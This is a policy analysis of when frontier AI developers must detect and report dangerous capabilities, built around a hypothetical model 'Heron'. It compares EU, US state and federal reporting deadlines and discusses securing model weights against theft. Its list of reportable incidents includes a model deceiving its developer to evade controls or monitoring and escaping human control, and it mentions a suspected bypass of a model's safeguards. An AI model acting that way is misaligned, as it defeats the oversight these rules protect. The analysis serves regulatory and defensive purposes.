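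The Code requires a full assessment before the model goes on the market, and also when the developer has reasonable grounds to believe that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. Reasons it might no longer hold include further post-training, new tools, and better evaluation methods, any of which could lead a developer to find a released model more dangerous than expected. For its most capable models on the market, a developer must also send an updated report at least every six months to the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. No update is needed for a model that hasn't changed, will be replaced by a more capable one within a month, or is no riskier than a model already found safe.

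This makes it much harder to avoid testing, but the developer chooses the trigger points and only has to describe and justify them. The lighter evaluations are also exempt from the Code's standards for rigour and elicitation. A full assessment requires testers at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse the model. Lighter evaluations have no such requirement, so an automated check in week eight of training could miss an ability that a competent criminal would find.

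The spacing of tests also affects when a crossing is found. Hastings-Woodhouse reports that developers' earlier policies called for new tests each time effective compute (training compute adjusted for better methods) grew by a set factor: two for OpenAI, four for Anthropic and six for Google DeepMind. If Heron trains at a constant speed and its methods stay the same, it reaches 10²⁵ FLOP after two weeks. Counting from there, OpenAI's rule requires tests in weeks four and eight, Anthropic's in week eight, and Google DeepMind's in week twelve. None of these tests would catch the week-nine crossing before the end of the run, because each doubling takes longer than the one before. A test every two weeks would catch it in week ten. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends combining compute intervals with regular dates and immediate reports of listed abilities, but the quarterly interval she gives as an example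 would be too long for Heron.

### Treating a careless developer as if it knew

US consumer law covers companies that receive a warning and don't pursue it. Under the Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Substantial Product Hazard Reports*, a firm must report within 24 hours of getting information that "reasonably supports the conclusion" that its product has a defect that could create a substantial hazard, or that the product poses an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death. The firm shouldn't wait for certainty or complete risk estimates.

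If the information is not clearly reportable, the firm may investigate, normally for no more than ten days. After that, the agency treats the firm as having received and considered everything a diligent investigation would have found. Keeping bad news from managers doesn't protect the firm, because the agency counts information as the firm's own once it reaches any employee who could be expected to recognize its significance. The agency ordinarily allows at most five days for the information to reach the chief executive or the person responsible for reporting. Weekends and holidays don't count towards any of these periods.

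In the Heron case, the rule gives the company until April 19 to get the engineer's remark to the right person and until May 3 to investigate, assuming the periods run one after another. The report is due the next day, six weeks before the company actually made its finding. A developer could reasonably object that ten working days is too short for the investigation. Under the Code of Practice, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, which would move the end of the investigation to May 17. The consumer rule allows this extra time if a firm shows that it reasonably needed it.

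The rule is weaker against a developer that receives no warning because it never looked for one. The Consumer Product Safety Commission expects firms to know what a reasonable person in their position would know, but it mostly details how firms should follow up complaints, test results and other information they already have. Imputed knowledge therefore works best alongside compulsory tests, which supply the first warning.

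An AI law also couldn't copy the text unchanged. The duty applies to consumer products already in commerce, and Heron's March checkpoint was still on the training cluster. The idea of a defect also fits poorly. The agency explains that a sharp knife is not defective merely because it can injure, since its sharpness makes it useful. A developer could argue the same about a model that finds software flaws for defenders. A capability threshold avoids this argument because it depends on what the model can do, not on whether it is badly made.

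### Lower penalties for coming forward

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) reduces penalties for companies that find and disclose their own violations. EPA's *Incentives for Self-Policing* (2000) divides a civil penalty into the money a company saved by not complying and a punitive part based on how serious the violation was. A company that meets nine conditions pays none of the punitive part. If it meets all of them except systematic discovery (finding the violation through an audit or a compliance system), it pays a quarter of the punitive part. EPA will also generally not recommend criminal prosecution of the company, though the Justice Department makes the final decision.

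Suppose Heron's developer saved $2 million on security and faces a punitive penalty of $10 million. It would owe $12 million if a regulator found the problem, $4.5 million if the developer found it by accident and disclosed it, and $2 million if the developer found it through its own audit.

The company must disclose the violation within 21 calendar days of discovery and normally correct it within 60. Discovery happens when any officer, director, employee or agent has an objectively reasonable basis for believing that a violation "has, or may have, occurred". If the engineer's observation on April 12 met that test, disclosure would be due by May 3, and a developer that waited until its June finding to disclose would have lost the discount.

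This kind of leniency is useful only if the duty begins before the developer knows of the crossing, either when the model gains the ability or when the developer should have known about it. If the duty begins with actual knowledge, the developer has broken no rule before then. EPA excludes violations that a company finds through legally required monitoring, so an AI law that combined the same policy with compulsory testing would give no leniency for a crossing found in a required test. The developer would have an incentive to search beyond the required tests, but little reason to make the required ones as revealing as possible.

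The discount also excludes violations that may have presented an "imminent and substantial endangerment" to the public. Keeping weights that could help someone attack a power grid on a poorly protected server might well meet that description. Developers would then lose the discount in the cases where a regulator most needs to hear from them. As of 2000, EPA had never used this exclusion to refuse leniency, but legislators should decide in advance whether it applies to dangerous models.

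The evidence that leniency works is encouraging but limited. By October 1999, about 670 organisations had disclosed actual or potential violations at more than 2,700 facilities under EPA's policy, and 88% of respondents to a survey of users said they would use it again. These figures suggest that companies like the policy, but they don't measure how many violations would otherwise have stayed hidden. A 1995 Price Waterhouse survey, which EPA cites, may be more informative. Over 90% of the companies that carried out audits said one reason was to find violations before government inspectors did. If that is right, leniency needs a credible threat of inspection, and an AI regulator without expert staff and access to models would struggle to provide one.

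### Who decides, and how to reverse a mistake

Developers, outside evaluators and governments can disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold. The Code of Practice leaves the decision with the developer. It generally requires independent evaluators to take part in a full assessment, but a developer that can't find qualified ones may proceed without them and must account for the extra uncertainty. Evaluators can't veto the decision, but the AI Office receives their available reports, and the developer must explain whether and how their input affected its decision. The notification duty in Article 52 of the AI Act is separate from this process.

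The Consumer Product Safety Commission handles disagreement better, because it separates reporting a possible hazard from deciding whether one exists. A firm can file a report and deny in the same document that its product is hazardous. Agency staff then make a preliminary determination. If the firm contests the case, the Commission decides or, where the danger is imminent, asks a court to decide. A long dispute therefore doesn't delay the warning. An AI law could do the same for a developer that has an alarming test result but honestly believes the test is wrong.

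Governments sometimes act first. On June 12, 2026, three days after Fable 5's release, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those Anthropic employs. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. and that the company had to disable both models for every customer to comply. aicentral reports that requests to the models were returning errors by 9:59 p.m.

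The order concerned a suspected way around Fable 5's safeguards, not a formal capability threshold, but it shows how an authority might make a declaration. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a bypass, and said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor flaws, all previously known, which other public models could find without any bypass. It also suspected that no developer could currently make a model perfectly resistant to such techniques. If so, a standard that any single bypass could meet would apply to every frontier model. This is one side's account, and the government may have had evidence that it didn't share. But a developer can't fix the problem, or show that there isn't one, without knowing the grounds for the order.

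A mistaken finding is easier to reverse if the law specifies what would disprove it. In the consumer system, staff can conclude that there is no substantial hazard and tell the firm it has met its reporting obligation, but the obligation returns if new information appears. Under the Code of Practice, a developer that finds the risks unacceptable adds protections and repeats the assessment. An updated report to the AI Office must record what changed and why.

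When a finding is based on "cannot rule out", the natural remedy is more testing. If Heron's developer acted after 20 failed attempts and the regulator wants to rule out a success rate of 1%, 279 further failures would be enough. A single success among the further attempts would raise the total needed to about 470. The regulator should also insist on elicitation at least as strong as in the original test, because a developer that wants its model cleared has the same reason to test weakly as one that wants to avoid a finding in the first place.

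## Deadlines for telling the authorities

The EU's AI Act requires a developer to notify the European Commission when a model becomes one of the most capable in the world. The notice is usually due before training ends, and sometimes before it starts, so the developer mostly reports the model's size and can't report what the finished model can do.

### The two-week notice in Europe

Article 51 of the Act classifies a general-purpose model as one "with systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This definition is relative to other models and sets no fixed level of danger. A model that passes the Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold is presumed to have such capabilities. The Commission can also decide on its own to classify a model this way.

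Under Article 52 (text as of July 27, 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page), a developer must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the condition or "it becomes known that it will be met". Suppose Heron's pre-training begins on January 4, 2027. If the developer approved a budget of 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP on November 2, 2026, it knew that day that Heron would pass the threshold, and its notice was due by November 16.

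*Recital 112* of the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that such early notice lets the AI Office and the developer start talking before release. This matters most for models a developer plans to publish for download, because the rules are harder to apply once the weights are public.

The developer may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficient, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk. The early deadline makes such arguments harder to support. In November, Heron's developer could argue only from its plans and from earlier models, since there was nothing to test.

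If a developer fails to notify the Commission, the Commission can designate the model once it learns of it. It can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer must wait at least six months before asking for a reassessment, and must give objective, detailed reasons that have arisen since the decision. If the Commission designated a model on September 13, 2027, the developer could first ask on March 13, 2028, and after a refusal would have to wait another six months to ask again.

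Article 52 doesn't require a second notice when a model already classified as having systemic risk gains a dangerous ability. Heron's developer has already sent its notice when the March 5 checkpoint becomes able to build cyberattacks unaided, so it doesn't have to send another under Article 52. Heron would be on the Commission's published list of models with systemic risk both before and after the crossing.

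A model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP may still match the most advanced models, perhaps because its developer distilled it from a larger one. It then meets the condition for notification under Article 52 through its capabilities alone. On a literal reading, the two-week period starts on the day the model has those capabilities, so the deadline could pass before anyone has run the test that would reveal them.

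These duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), developers of models released before August 2, 2025 have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* partly fills the gap for companies that sign it. Each signatory must write a safety framework and approve it within four weeks of its Article 52 notice, then give it to the AI Office within five business days of approval. The framework must include an estimate of when the company will have a model in a higher risk tier than any of its existing ones. The Office therefore gets a forecast of the next crossing, but that forecast will be wrong whenever a crossing surprises the developer.

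Signatories report an actual crossing in the Model Report, which explains why a model's risks are acceptable. The report is first due when the model goes on the market, so a signatory that discovers a crossing during training or internal deployment may not yet have a report to update. A change in a model's capabilities can require the signatory to reassess its framework, and it must send any revised version to the AI Office with an explanation of the changes. But a signatory that thinks its framework already covers the new capability has no revision to send.

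The Code is stricter after release. A signatory must update its Model Report whenever it has to repeat its full risk assessment. If the reason is a deliberate change to the model, such as more post-training, the company must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market. If the company has learned something new about an unchanged model, it has "a reasonable amount of time" to finish. It must then send the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it. The company can take up to 15 more business days if the Office has an interim report and accepts that the company is acting in good faith.

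The only fixed deadline starts when the company approves its own update. Suppose Heron were already on the market when its developer made the finding on June 14. New evaluations lasting 20 business days would end on July 12. If approval took another week, until July 19, the AI Office would have the update by July 26, six weeks after the finding. The company could plausibly call that reasonable.

The Code sets much shorter deadlines once something has gone wrong. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. Each period starts when the company knows, or suspects with "reasonable likelihood", that its model was involved. Theft of the model's weights counts as a cybersecurity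 breach even if nobody has used them yet.

### California, New York and Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, is the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. Its reporting duties begin on January 1, 2026, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. The act applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliated companies, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

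California's law does not cover Heron, however dangerous it is, because its pre-training used 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the threshold is 10²⁶. Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count towards the total, but Heron would need another 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to reach the threshold, two-thirds as much as its pre-training used.

A frontier developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The law recognises four kinds:

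- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

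A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, certain crimes the model commits without human supervision, or the model's escape from human control.

Under California law, crossing a capability threshold is not reportable in itself. Even theft of the model's weights is not reportable until someone is hurt. Deception by the model is the only kind of incident that counts without any harm, and a model can gain a dangerous ability without deceiving anyone. The 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life applies only where there is already a critical safety incident. OpenAI's conclusion in August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra did not alone start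 the state's 15-day reporting deadline.

In its findings, the legislature justified incident reports as a way for the government to respond if "advanced capabilities emerge" that may threaten the public. Oddly, the definition it then adopted leaves out the emergence of such capabilities.

New York's RAISE Act has almost the same finding and the same four kinds of incident as California's law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the governor signed the original law on December 19, 2025 and an amendment on March 27, 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It uses California's compute and revenue thresholds but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when they determine that one has occurred or learn facts that support a reasonable belief that one has. Reports go to a new office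 in the Department of Financial Services. That office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so New York could perhaps require notice of a crossing without another statute.

Illinois modelled its law, SB 315, on the other two. Governor Pritzker signed it on July 6, 2026, according to Carahsoft's *IL AI Safety Measures Act*. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the same deadlines of 72 hours from a reasonable belief, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* also defines catastrophic risk with the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, so crossing a capability threshold without causing harm is probably not reportable there either.

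The Illinois law takes effect on January 1, 2027, and Carahsoft says incident reporting begins that day. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists only the disclosure statement and the whistleblower rules as starting then, and says safety frameworks and independent audits start on January 1, 2028. An auditor could discover a threshold crossing that the developer had not disclosed, but an annual audit might come many months too late.

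California and New York require all frontier developers to report incidents, but their fines for failing to report apply only to large developers. The maximum fine in California is $1 million per violation. In New York, it is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one.

### What the internal-use summaries would reveal

California, New York and Illinois all require large developers to send summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. Illinois collects these through its emergency management agency, according to Illinois Senate Republicans' *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026). In California and New York, the summaries are due every three months unless the developer has another reasonable schedule. New York's office must agree to that schedule, but a developer in California only has to communicate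 it in writing.

Whether a summary reveals that a model has crossed a threshold depends on the kind of danger the model poses. If Heron can attack computer networks unaided, a serious assessment of its use inside the company should discuss that, because Heron could attack the company's own systems. If Heron can instead help design a biological weapon, the developer could honestly conclude that a few trusted scientists using it pose little risk. The main danger would then be theft of the model's weights, which a summary of internal-use risk need not discuss. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has made, so a developer that hasn't assessed a checkpoint has nothing to summarise.

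Large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments when they deploy a new or substantially modified model. In California and New York, deployment includes giving a model to outside partners, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. These summaries would reveal many crossings, but only at deployment. If better tests later reveal a crossing in an unchanged model, this duty does not require a new summary.

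California's one faster route is a report by an employee. A developer may not punish employees responsible for handling critical safety risks if they tell the Attorney General or a federal authority that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. The employees need reasonable cause to believe this, but they are protected even if nobody has been harmed, so they may report a crossing that the company has no duty to report.

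### The federal order of June 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), on June 2. It comes closer than the state laws to basing notice on a model's capabilities, but it covers only cyberattack capabilities and only companies that volunteer. According to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*, the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had 60 days to create a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The agencies would also set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

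They had the same 60 days, until August 1, to design a voluntary framework for developers to deal with the government before releasing a model, according to Rubin, Gass and colleagues' *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework* (2026). The government can have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to other trusted partners. A May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

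Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements. A developer that takes part would probably disclose before release that its model had crossed a cyber capability threshold, but the order does not require other developers to do so. The 30-day period also depends on the release date, so the order sets no deadline for models kept for internal use.

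The same month, Anthropic (2026) proposed a mandatory federal system in its *Advanced AI Framework*. It would apply to models above 10²⁵ FLOP from companies with more than $500 million in annual AI revenue or $1 billion in annual AI research spending. Developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, which would include theft of model weights even if nobody was hurt. They would also have to publish a risk report at least every six months, describing material changes in capability and covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. These reports would close the gap that state law leaves for internal models, but a developer could still wait almost six months to disclose that a model had crossed a capability threshold.

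California and New York can each accept compliance with an equivalent or stricter federal reporting rule in place of their own, although New York would still require copies of the reports.

### Older safety laws and the deadlines compared

Older US safety laws, such as the 24-hour rule for consumer products, often require companies to report a hazard even if no one has been injured. Federal vehicle rules give a manufacturer five working days to report a defect after determining that it is related to safety. Under section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act, a company that makes, processes or distributes a chemical must immediately report information that reasonably supports the conclusion that the chemical presents a substantial risk, though EPA's guidance generally allows 30 calendar days.

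| Rule | What starts the clock | Deadline | Is danger without harm enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | Model meets the systemic-risk condition, or it becomes known that it will | 2 weeks | Yes, but only on entering the class |
| EU Code, Model Report update | Company approves the update | 5 business days | Yes, after release |
| EU Code, serious incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days | No, but theft of weights counts |
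| California SB 53 | Discovery of an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Only for deception by the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Only for deception by the model |
| Illinois SB 315 | Reasonable belief | 72 hours, or 24 hours | Probably as in New York |
| Internal-use summaries, California and New York | Regular schedule | Usually every 3 months | Yes, if an assessment covers it |
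| Executive Order 14409 (voluntary) | Planned release to trusted partners | Up to 30 days' access beforehand | Yes, for cyber capabilities |
| US consumer products | Information pointing to a hazard | 24 hours | Yes |
| US vehicles | Determination of a safety defect | 5 working days | Yes |
| US chemicals | Information pointing to a substantial risk | 30 calendar days | Yes |

The chemical rule is probably the best match for a capability finding. It covers test results even when the substance works as its maker intended, so a developer could not escape a similar rule by arguing that its model has no defect.

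### Heron's calendar for 2027

In this version of the example, Heron has twice as many parameters and is trained on twice as much text. Training therefore takes 2.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which brings Heron under the state laws. Its developer is large, has signed the Code and operates in all three states. If training runs at a constant speed, Heron passes 10²⁵ FLOP on January 7 and 10²⁶ on February 8. The developer does not have to send a new notice on either date, because it notified the Commission in November.

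Neither the crossing on March 5 nor the engineer's observation on April 12 creates a duty to notify anyone. The developer makes its finding on June 14, and under a rule like the one for chemicals, it would have to report by July 14. Under the AI laws, the crossing would likely first appear in the internal-use summary for the second quarter, due around June 30, if the developer has assessed the ability by then.

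The developer plans to give Heron to commercial partners in Europe and the United States on August 16. Its Model Report for the AI Office and its public reports under the Californian and New York laws are due by that date. If the developer joins the federal scheme, it could give the government access from July 17. A developer that skipped the scheme and left the ability out of its internal-use summary could therefore wait 63 days after the finding, or 164 days after the crossing, before telling any authority.

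The theft of May 20 shows how the incident rules differ. If the developer discovers the theft on June 21, the Code requires a report by June 26, but the Californian and New York duties don't yet apply. On August 2 the thief uses Heron to shut down a hospital's network, and a patient dies. The developer learns of the connection on August 4. It must then notify New York and Illinois within 72 hours, by August 7, report the death to the AI Office by August 14, and notify California by August 19. If other patients are still in imminent danger, the developer has until August 5 to alert a suitable authority in each state.

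### What earlier notice would cost

A duty to report a crossing soon after the finding would close most of these gaps, but first findings are often wrong. Suppose a developer tests 100 checkpoints, five of which are above a threshold, with a quick test that catches 90% of those five and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The test would flag about 14 checkpoints, only about a third of them correctly. Retesting those 14 with the same error rates would leave about five, four of them correctly flagged. This assumes the two tests make independent mistakes, which is optimistic if both use the same tools and prompts. If the second test takes 20 business days, waiting for it gives the authority more reliable information but delays the report by four weeks.

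Nine false alarms matter a great deal if each one leads to an order like the one that forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 within hours, but little if each leads only to a phone call and some questions. A developer that expects such an order will want to be very sure before it reports anything. Under the Code, reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, and a duty to report crossings would need at least that assurance.

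A notice can also help thieves, since anyone who sees it learns that Heron's developer has valuable weights that, as of June 14, it has not properly protected. California exempts incident reports and internal-use summaries from its public records law, and its legislature found that disclosure could threaten public safety. It also limits access to the summaries to officials who need to know. New York meant to create a similar exemption, but *S. 8828* applies it to internal-use reports made under section 1421, while the duty to submit them is in section 1422. A court would probably treat this as a drafting error, but a developer deciding how much to put in writing might not want to rely on that.

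Each additional recipient of the notice increases the risk of a leak. The first notice could leave out where the weights are stored and how the company protects them. The developer can also restrict access to the weights before it sends the notice. Restricting access should take hours or days, much less time than a full security upgrade.

It is less clear what the agencies would do with the information. In California, SB 53 sends reports to an emergency services office, which must review them and produce an anonymised annual summary, and may pass them to other parts of government. The Act does not equip the office to test models. New York's office can charge developers for its costs and so could hire specialists, but it doesn't start work under the state's Act until 2027. The EU's AI Office is better placed, since the Commission can now demand information and access to models. In the United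 States, a federal body with technical staff could at least repeat the test and warn the owners of vulnerable systems. Anthropic's proposal would share incident reports with national laboratories.

On balance, early notice is a good idea if the first notice is short, confidential and sent to one agency that can evaluate a model. In it, the company would name the threshold, describe the evidence and say when the next test will finish. The Code already handles serious incidents this way, with an initial report of what the company knows, updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the incident is resolved. Under a 72-hour deadline, Heron's developer would have to send the first notice by June 17, while the second test was still running.

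## Upgrading the security of weights already stored

When the developer sends that first notice on June 17, 2027, Heron's dangerous weights have been in storage for 104 days. The notice doesn't protect them, and the developer set up the storage for a less dangerous model, so it now has to strengthen that storage while staff and testers are still using the files.

### RAND's five security levels

The most widely used scale for protecting weights sorts security by the attackers it should stop. It comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, for which RAND (2024) interviewed more than 30 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government.

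| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs, a cloud provider's standard protection |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of all copies, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, industrial spies and insiders | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard, two independent layers of defence |
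| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights in use, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a completely isolated network, eight layers |

Each level includes everything in the levels below it. The most capable states can run SL4-class operations more than 100 times a year, while SL5 concerns the handful of operations they treat as top priorities. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 not yet achievable.

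The levels link defences to attackers, but they don't specify which level a given capability requires. A legislature would have to decide, for example, that a model able to build cyberattacks unaided needs SL4. It would also be relying on a contested list. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but they disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3's measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. RAND says its lists are benchmarks and not a complete standard.

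### From inventory to certificate

Suppose the developer kept Heron at SL2 and now needs SL4. It starts by listing every copy, because a thief needs only one. The 2027 version of Heron has a trillion parameters, so each copy takes up two terabytes. There may be 200 checkpoints on the training cluster, backups of those checkpoints, the finished weights on the servers that answer staff, fine-tuned versions in research folders, and further copies at a cloud company and an outside tester. RAND lists extra, less secure copies as a separate theft route that works even if the rest of the company's security is excellent. A speaker in *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says weights are sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops.

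A good register of copies turns this search into a check, but it lists only the copies people registered. The developer can also scan its storage for very large files and for the digital fingerprints of known checkpoints. Compressing or fine-tuning the weights changes their fingerprint, so the team has to ask people as well. The developer can search for weights because they are files, but it cannot inventory its training methods. RAND's later report *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that these methods are scattered across code, documents and people's heads, and that someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation.

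The developer then cancels everyone's permission to read the weights, replaces passwords and login tokens, and restores access only to people who need it, such as the team running the second test. Some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to the low tens of people, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Better software eases this conflict by letting researchers prompt a model, and even train it further, without being able to copy the weights.

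Next, the developer moves the weights to better-protected machines or re-encrypts them. Many storage systems encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt that key with a master key. Replacing the master key takes seconds, but anyone who has copied a file's key can still open the file, so after a suspected break-in the developer has to re-encrypt the files themselves with new keys. At one gigabyte a second, re-encrypting 200 checkpoints takes a little over four and a half days.

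The developer can delete most of those checkpoints, since few are worth keeping, and ask the cloud company and the tester to delete theirs. Before anything is deleted, the developer should save its access logs and whatever a regulator may need to repeat the tests. Destroying every copy of the key to an encrypted backup has the same effect as erasing the data. Anthropic proposed in June 2026 that the law require partners that must keep a copy to secure it in proportion to the harm a leak could do. The requirement would also cover outside evaluators who hold versions with fewer safeguards.

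The search for past theft can start as soon as the logs are safe. Investigators look for large outgoing transfers, unusual reads of checkpoint files, and logins at unusual times or from unusual places. In Heron's case, they discover the May 20 theft on June 21, a week after the finding. A clean result would have been only partly reassuring, since an intruder with enough control can alter the logs. RAND recommends protecting logs in hardware only at SL4 and above. If the estimated chance of a theft was 2.9% before the search, and such a search catches 70% of thefts, the chance after a clean result is still about 0.9%.

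Finally, someone has to certify that the upgrade works. Useful tests at SL4 include trying to smuggle the weights out, by hand and with automated tools. A developer's own statement is weaker evidence than an outsider's, but an outside inspector also needs a standard to inspect against and a regulator willing to act on the result. A separate RAND study of nuclear, chemical and health care security lists four foundations of a working compliance system: clear requirements, capable institutions, verification and enforcement.

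### What takes days and what takes years

A developer that knows where its copies of the weights are can cancel permissions, replace passwords, disconnect a storage system from the internet and delete surplus checkpoints within hours or days. Building safer software for researchers, vetting staff and hiring people with experience of state hackers probably take months. These are rough estimates, since RAND gives no timetable for individual controls.

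New hardware takes the longest to put in place. At SL4, RAND no longer trusts ordinary software with the most critical protections, so a chip or other device has to enforce them, and a data centre may need to be rebuilt around it. One such measure is confidential computing, in which a processor keeps data encrypted in memory and shields it even from the machine's administrators. In mid-2024, RAND described it as feasible in the near term but not ready for production. SecurityWeek reported the same year that putting all the necessary measures in place could take five years. RAND normally advises a company to finish one level before investing in the next, but says a company in a hurry may have to start the slow measures for higher levels in parallel.

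A developer that needs SL4 in June 2027 can therefore reach something like SL3 over the following months and make up part of the difference by restricting use of the model. Encryption on disk does little to protect a model that thousands of people are using, because the weights have to be decrypted to produce answers. If nobody is using a checkpoint, the developer can store it offline in a vault.

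### What the exposure window costs

If thefts occur at a constant rate *r* per year, the chance of at least one theft in *T* years is

$$P = 1 - e^{-rT}$$

The rates in this example are invented. If the chance of theft in a year is 10%, then *r* = −ln 0.9 ≈ 0.105, and the chance that the weights are stolen during a 90-day upgrade is 2.6%. With a yearly chance of 1%, it is 0.25%, and with 50%, it is 16%. No one can determine the right rate from past thefts. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

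The weights have been exposed to theft since March 5, when the first dangerous checkpoint was saved to disk. At the 10% annual rate, the chance of theft during the 101 days before the finding is 2.9%, and no upgrade can reduce that part of the risk. The rate may also rise after the finding, especially if the developer announces it, as OpenAI did with Astra within a day. If the news tripled the rate, the chance of theft during the 90-day upgrade would rise from 2.6% to 7.5%.

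Deleting copies of the weights reduces the risk of theft because each copy adds to it. Suppose the 10% risk comes in equal parts from five places: the training cluster, the backups, the research folders, the cloud company and the tester. If the developer deletes the copies in four of them within three days, the chance of theft over the 90 days drops from 2.6% to 0.6%, even before anyone installs new hardware.

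A security upgrade can't undo an earlier theft, because the stolen copy works as well as the original. To run it, the thief needs computing power and a description of the model's structure. RAND estimated in 2024 that the computing power would cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens, and an expert may be able to infer the structure from the weights. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy, update it or turn it off. According to RAND, at least one model that was among the most capable of its time had leaked irreversibly by 2024. Upgrading security after a theft still protects the weights from other thieves, unless someone has published the stolen copy.

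### Limits on outgoing data

Because weights are large, capping the speed at which data can leave the machines that hold them gives a developer time to stop a theft that has already begun. One terabyte takes about 22 hours to transfer at 100 megabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

Copying Heron's two terabytes over the slower connection would take 185 days. A thief who began on May 20 would have had about 14% of the file by the finding on June 14, and part of a model is generally useless. Even if the thief had first compressed the weights to a quarter of their size, the copying would have been only a little over half finished. The thief would also have had to use the whole connection, which would have blocked everyone else. If the thief hid the copying in 1% of the traffic, it would take about 50 years.

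The experts in RAND's study disagreed strongly about such caps. Some thought them extremely useful and hardly noticeable to legitimate users, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. The disagreement may reflect differences in how many people use a model and how the cap is applied. At about four bytes per token, 1 megabit a second carries about 31,000 tokens a second, or roughly 600 conversations at 50 tokens a second each. That is plenty for a test team but far too little for a popular chatbot. A company could give each of 100 servers its own 1-megabit connection, but a thief who controlled all of them could then take a terabyte in 22 hours. The cap therefore has to cover all the connections together, and even then it doesn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

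### The European duties

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of a model with systemic risk to ensure an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* lists specific measures for meeting this duty. Signatories must keep a secure register of every device and location where they store the weights, and receive an alert when somebody copies them to an unmanaged device. They must encrypt stored weights with at least 256-bit security, decrypt them only into temporary memory, and use confidential computing "as appropriate". They must also check at least every six months which people and programs still need access.

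The list also includes background checks, regular break-in tests and limits on output rates. Signatories may replace most of the specific measures with others that achieve the same objective. They need independent security reviews only if their own expertise is inadequate, and each company judges this for itself.

Each signatory sets a Security Goal that specifies which attackers it will defend against. The goal must cover at least outside attackers who don't work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the company expects, which corresponds roughly to SL3. The company must consider the "current and expected capabilities" of its models, and it may introduce the protections in stages as those capabilities grow.

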